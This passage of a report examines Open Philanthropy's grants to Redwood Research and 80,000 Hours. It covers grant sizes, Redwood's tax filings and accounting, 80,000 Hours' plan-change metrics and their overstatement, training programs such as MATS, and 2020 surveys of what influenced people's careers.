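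Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do little about this. Redwood's policy, as Siviq reproduces it from the 2024 filing, covers transactions in which a director has a financial interest, but an unpaid director gains nothing financially from a grant.

The critics did not show that these ties had changed any decision, and Beckstead, not Karnofsky, investigated the 2021 grants. But Open Philanthropy published so little of its reasoning that outsiders could not check whether it had judged Redwood as strictly as organizations without such ties.

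### Too much too soon?

The critics would have preferred smaller grants to more people. One of them suggested giving about $100,000 each to 20 early-career researchers for a year, then more to those who did well. A commenter made a similar point by comparing Redwood to start-ups, which typically raise around $2 million for their first year or two and $10 million in the next round.

Nanda doubted that a smaller grant to Redwood would have meant more money for anyone else. He thought Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but lacked the time and expertise to judge more grants. Steinhardt answered that Redwood had taken up grantmakers' time too, and that Open Philanthropy had passed over some excellent academics. An Open Philanthropy employee partly conceded the point and admitted being slow to contact people Steinhardt had recommended, at first because of emergency work after FTX collapsed.

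Redwood spent only $2.3 million in 2021, a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave it. A large reserve helps a new lab recruit, since engineers who leave secure jobs want to know their salaries will last. But a much smaller grant would have paid for the same year's work, and Open Philanthropy could have looked at the results before financing more growth. Instead it recommended another $10.7 million in August 2022, a month before Redwood's staff wrote that the injury project had fallen well short of its goal. The founders' main regret was hiring before they knew what they wanted to do, and a tighter budget would have made such early hiring harder.

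### Later grants and the missing revenue of 2024

Open Philanthropy intended the 2022 grant to last 18 months and followed it with $5.3 million in 2023. The table lists its grants alongside the figures in Redwood's tax filings, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Open Philanthropy grants | All contributions | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.4 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
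| 2022 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
| 2023 | 5.3, plus 3.0 for Constellation | 9.4 | 12.6 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | – | 0.01 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

Other donors gave Redwood about $4.5 million in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.27 million at some point before the critique. The source of the rest is unclear because charities need not name their donors publicly. The FTX-backed Future Fund awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received the money.

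Redwood reported total revenue of $22,060 for 2024, down from $10 million in 2023. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 commentary, treats the drop as a sign that relying on a few large grants makes a lab fragile, though it notes that the cause is unknown. Open Philanthropy's general support alone made up 72% of the contributions Redwood reported from 2021 to 2024.

The drop itself is weaker evidence of fragility because of how charities record grants. Redwood uses accrual accounting, under which a charity normally records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor commits the money, even if it must last several years. If Redwood had spread its August 2022 grant evenly over 18 months, only about $3 million would have counted as 2022 revenue. It reported $12 million in contributions that year, so it almost certainly recorded the whole grant at once. A lab can therefore report almost no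 revenue in a year with no new grant while it spends money from earlier years.

Redwood had also become much smaller, reporting six employees in 2024. The office's income now went to Constellation, which had revenue of $12.6 million that year, according to Lucidodata's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. Redwood spent $2.9 million, including a final transfer of $680,000 in money and property to Constellation. Its net assets could have covered nearly three more years of its other costs, which came to about $2.2 million.

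## Did funding career advice and training bring more people into AI safety?

Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $9.9 million in four grants between 2017 and 2020, slightly more than it gave Redwood in 2021. 80,000 Hours, a charity that began in 2011 and is named after the approximate number of hours in a career, offers free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. Its advice very likely brought some people into AI safety and got others there sooner. The number of people is uncertain because 80,000 Hours for years claimed more credit than Open Philanthropy thought it deserved.

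All four grants to 80,000 Hours were for general support, and they came from Open Philanthropy's program for growing effective altruism, not its AI program. They therefore also supported its work steering people toward preventing pandemics, researching global priorities and working at effective altruist charities. The share that went to AI is unknown because 80,000 Hours reported its spending by type, such as salaries and rent.

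### From reader to researcher

In 2015, staff at 80,000 Hours decided that technical AI safety researchers were among the people effective altruism most lacked. They published a guide to the career, identified 46 people with relevant degrees who wanted to enter the field because of 80,000 Hours, and found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that by December 2016, one of them had a job at a leading AI company and another had one at a Cambridge research center.

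AI safety became 80,000 Hours' largest focus in 2017. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes how the advice worked. Articles and podcast episodes described a career and invited people to apply for a call. Staff chose the applicants they thought they could help most, talked through their options for 30 to 60 minutes, and introduced them to researchers or told them about jobs and funding. In September 2017, about 163,000 people visited the website, 225 applied for advice, and staff advised 41. Staff recorded seven large career changes that month, most of them from earlier calls.

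By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours counted more than 15 graduate students who were aiming to do technical AI safety research because of its help. One had published a paper on the subject. More than half of the people it had moved toward technical work were in their early or mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and already knew of effective altruism.

Others went into policy. Before applying to 80,000 Hours for advice in 2017, one Harvard law student had expected to practice corporate, environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The student estimated a less than 5% chance of having taken this path without 80,000 Hours, which the organization thought was probably too low.

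The job board, which started in 2017 with about ten vacancies, took longer to show results. At the end of that year, staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it. A year later it had 20,000 views a month and had led to several hires, including at DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. The podcast grew from 4,000 to 15,000 subscribers in 2018. Staff advised 217 people in calls that year, while 3,800 joined the waiting list.

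Some of this audience later applied for research funding. The Long-Term Future Fund received three times as many applications in November 2020 as in its previous round. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka guessed that the increase was largely due to better outreach, particularly through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter. The number of high-quality applications only doubled, so the average applicant was weaker.

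### The case for the first grant

Open Philanthropy based its first grant to 80,000 Hours, $1,125,000 in 2017, on the organization's record of changing people's career plans. 80,000 Hours counted a "significant plan change" when someone said its work had led them to switch career plans and they expected to do more good as a result. Staff scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10, where a 1 was meant to be worth about as much as one person pledging to give 10% of their income to charity. In 2016, 793 changes scored 0.1, 653 scored 1 and 19 scored 10, for a total of about 922 points.

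By November 2016, 80,000 Hours had recorded about 1,505 points since its founding and had spent £709,582, or £472 per point. Nick Beckstead, the grant investigator, was fairly confident that at least half of the points represented meaningful and valuable changes. If exactly half did, each of those points cost about £943. 80,000 Hours thought that counting the money staff could have donated by taking better-paid jobs might add 40% to 100% to its costs in 2016.

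Even the higher cost looks small compared with the benefit that 80,000 Hours claimed. Giving What We Can, which runs the pledge, valued 115 pledges at about £5 million in donations, or roughly £43,000 each. So the grant could still have been worthwhile if far fewer of the changes were real, provided the pledge estimate was roughly right.

The calculation is much less informative about AI safety. Only 4 of the 32 changes that staff scored 10 in 2015 and 2016 involved AI safety or machine learning, while 16 were moves to effective altruist organizations. In a random sample of 30 changes scored 1, the most common change was taking the pledge.

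Beckstead also had complaints, which Open Philanthropy (2017) published with the grant. Some of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy" and gave it more credit than Open Philanthropy thought reasonable. They understated the role of other effective altruists, who might have persuaded the same people a little later. Many of the biggest successes had also come from personal networking, which would be hard to scale up. For example, Ben Garfinkel became an AI policy researcher after an 80,000 Hours employee got talking to him over dinner at Yale, then offered him coaching, suggested employers and recommended a book on AI risk.

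### What happened in 2017

In December 2016, Open Philanthropy recorded five forecasts about the grant.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 points in 2017 | 66% | 1,205 on the original scale, about 2,400 on a new one |
| It claims at least 2,400 points in 2017 | 33% | No on the original scale, borderline on the new one |
| It hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | Yes: three, two of whom had worked there before |
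| It raises at least $750,000 from other donors by February 2017 | 70% | Yes: about $1 million |
| It raises at least $1.25 million from other donors by February 2017 | 35% | No |

The first forecast failed on the scale in use when Open Philanthropy made it. During 2017, 80,000 Hours staff became more confident that the best plan changes were worth far more than ten pledges, so they added scores of 100 and 1,000. One person with a score of 1,000 accounted for around 40% of the year's points. 80,000 Hours valued this person's career change at $20 million in donations, with a range from $700,000 to $60 million. That was more than a third of the value it assigned to everything it had recorded since 2011.

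80,000 Hours increased the number of changes scored 10 from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. It had stopped giving workshops and assigned two employees to advise people individually, because it had found that focusing on a narrower audience produced more large changes per hour.

It used little of the grant's marketing money, which was $125,000 for the first year and about $375,000 for the second if the results were good. Staff spent $11,000 on a Facebook campaign that brought in 3,500 newsletter subscribers and three changes scored 1. They estimated that further advertising would cost between $400 and $6,000 per point, compared with their current cost of under $500, and decided not to expand it.

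### A grant tied to other donors

Open Philanthropy announced in advance how it would set the 2018 grant. The amount would be the smallest of three figures:

- $1.25 million
- what 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- what it needed to bring its bank balance to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy would match other donors' gifts to 80,000 Hours dollar for dollar, up to $1.25 million, as long as the bank balance allowed it. If other donors gave $2 million, for instance, Open Philanthropy would give $1.25 million.

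Open Philanthropy expected the formula to produce a grant of between $750,000 and $1.25 million. The grant came to $510,000, and Open Philanthropy confirmed that money from other donors had been the limit. The limit based on 80,000 Hours' bank balance would have allowed a grant of more than $2 million, since the organization expected to end 2017 with about $1.4 million in cash.

Open Philanthropy's figure of $510,000 from other donors is surprisingly low, because 80,000 Hours reported income of nearly $2 million in 2017. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's first grant leaves about $860,000 from others. However, $510,000 is almost exactly half of the $1.02 million that 80,000 Hours tried to raise that winter, when it asked other donors to match Open Philanthropy. Perhaps Open Philanthropy counted only gifts to that round.

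A cap like this keeps a charity from relying on one funder and gives other donors a reason to contribute. It also makes their support a test of whether the charity deserves more. This was a weak test for 80,000 Hours, because its five largest donors, including Open Philanthropy, had supplied 85% of its previous fundraising target.

### Larger grants and a stricter count

Open Philanthropy's next grant was nearly five times as large per year as the 2018 grant. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours* (2019) lists it as $4,795,803 over two years. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount of the 2020 grant, which Open Philanthropy announced as $3,457,284. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours* (2020) lists $2,893,125 for the same grant, so another donor may have paid the remaining $564,159.

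More money did not quickly produce more career changes. In *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd (2021) wrote that the organization, which he led, had probably caused fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. His main explanation was that its audience had grown quickly up to 2017, reaching many people who were easy to persuade but could be persuaded only once. The organization also hired more slowly than planned, adding about one person in 2020 instead of 2.5.

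These figures don't show that the larger grants failed. People took about two years on average to go from first using the website to reporting a large change, so much of the effect of the 2019 grant would have appeared after Todd's review. Staff had also become stricter about what they counted.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy contacted some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave it much less credit than it had given itself. She estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two, which is close to the discount Beckstead had allowed for in 2017. When 80,000 Hours staff checked their records, five changes that they had scored 100 or more no longer qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls the overstatement the most important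 mistake the organization discovered in 2019.

The usual error was to credit 80,000 Hours with causing a career change that it had only sped up. Michael Page left a law career to help manage the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later advised OpenAI on policy. He estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought his move out of law forward by two years. Gaining two years of someone's work is valuable in a small field, but far less valuable than gaining a whole career.

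80,000 Hours replaced the points with a thorough investigation of the most important changes and a simpler count of the rest. In 2020 it recorded 11 changes in the first group and 188 in the second, across all the problems it worked on.

Readers also thought 80,000 Hours favored AI careers more strongly than it did. In early 2020, a staff member asked several committed effective altruists how they thought 80,000 Hours ranked AI careers against other work on the long-term future. They guessed that it valued AI careers two to five times as highly as its staff did. 80,000 Hours regretted giving this impression, though the impression may have led more people into AI safety than staff intended.

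### Scholarships and training

Open Philanthropy also paid for training directly. Its AI Fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning began in 2018, and *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* reports a second class the following year. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave two AI researchers scholarships totaling about $159,000 over two years, or roughly $40,000 each per year, for tuition, living costs and travel. Daniel Dewey, who made this discretionary grant, was looking for early-career researchers who were both qualified and "value-aligned", meaning that they shared the funder's concerns about AI.

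In March 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for stipends at a summer research program run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group that studies threats to humanity's survival. It also gave $195,000 to MATS, which grew out of the same Stanford group in late 2021 and pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Redwood's bootcamps, which began in January 2022, taught programmers the machine learning skills they would need for alignment research.

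The scholarships, the Stanford stipends and the MATS grant together cost about $564,000, less than 6% of what 80,000 Hours received. Their effects are easier to trace because each program paid or taught identifiable people. But the applicants already wanted to work on these problems, and some would have entered the field another way.

### Two surveys from 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey about what had influenced them, and 217 did. Most were working on the long-term future or interested in doing so, for example on AI risk, biosecurity or building up effective altruism. The survey probably took about three hours, and each respondent could receive $200 or have it donated to charity.

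The survey first asked respondents to list anything since their teenage years that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with similar people, and to choose the four most important influences. Respondents then rated 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups, from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", and named the three that had helped them most.

Among the 34 items, organizations received 60–70% of the credit. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, put 80,000 Hours in the top group of influences. That group also included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute, local and university groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

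The 60–70% figure excludes everything that was not on the list. When respondents could name anything, only about 38% of their answers were specific people or items from the list. The other answers included supportive families, an open mind and the effective altruism community in general. Organizations made up roughly 40% of that 38%, or about 15% of all answers.

The wording of the question also affected the rankings. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences without prompting. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy would read their answers with their names attached, and Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. 80,000 Hours ranked high either way, and was first or close to first in the unprompted answers.

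Open Philanthropy and its advisers had also chosen the respondents, looking for people whose careers they considered especially promising. Some of the advisers worked for organizations on the list. Open Philanthropy explained that the main results gave more weight to respondents whose careers seemed more valuable, and that the committee that set 80,000 Hours' 2020 grant helped assign the weights. People who had tried AI safety and left, or whom 80,000 Hours had put off, were mostly missing. Respondents also had to guess how their lives would otherwise have gone, as they had for 80,000 Hours' plan changes.

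A second survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, was open to anyone in effective altruism, so the funder did not select its respondents. It had about ten times as many respondents as the first survey. They could choose up to three things that had most helped them do good. The 80,000 Hours website came second, just behind personal contacts, with 37.1% choosing it, and 20.6% chose the podcast. But 9.6% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had harmed their involvement in effective altruism, more than said so about anything else except personal contacts. Rethink Priorities thought this was partly because so many people had used 80,000 Hours.

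The two groups were quite different. About 44% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top universities, compared with about 15% in the previous year's open survey. Since both groups ranked 80,000 Hours highly, it probably did influence people within effective altruism. Neither survey covers researchers who came to AI safety from outside the movement, so neither can show how much of the field entered because of 80,000 Hours.

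### Careers in AI safety since 2021

The training programs have grown since these grants. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* reports that MATS takes more than 100 participants a year and that 78% of its alumni work on alignment. Most participants therefore seem to stay in the field, but the percentage doesn't measure how many entered because of MATS, which selects people who already want to do this research.

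80,000 Hours has moved much closer to the AI focus that readers once wrongly thought it had. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on helping the development of artificial general intelligence go well, because it thought leading companies could plausibly build it by 2030. It now tries to explain the risks to more people and help them find jobs in the field, while keeping its older advice on other careers available.
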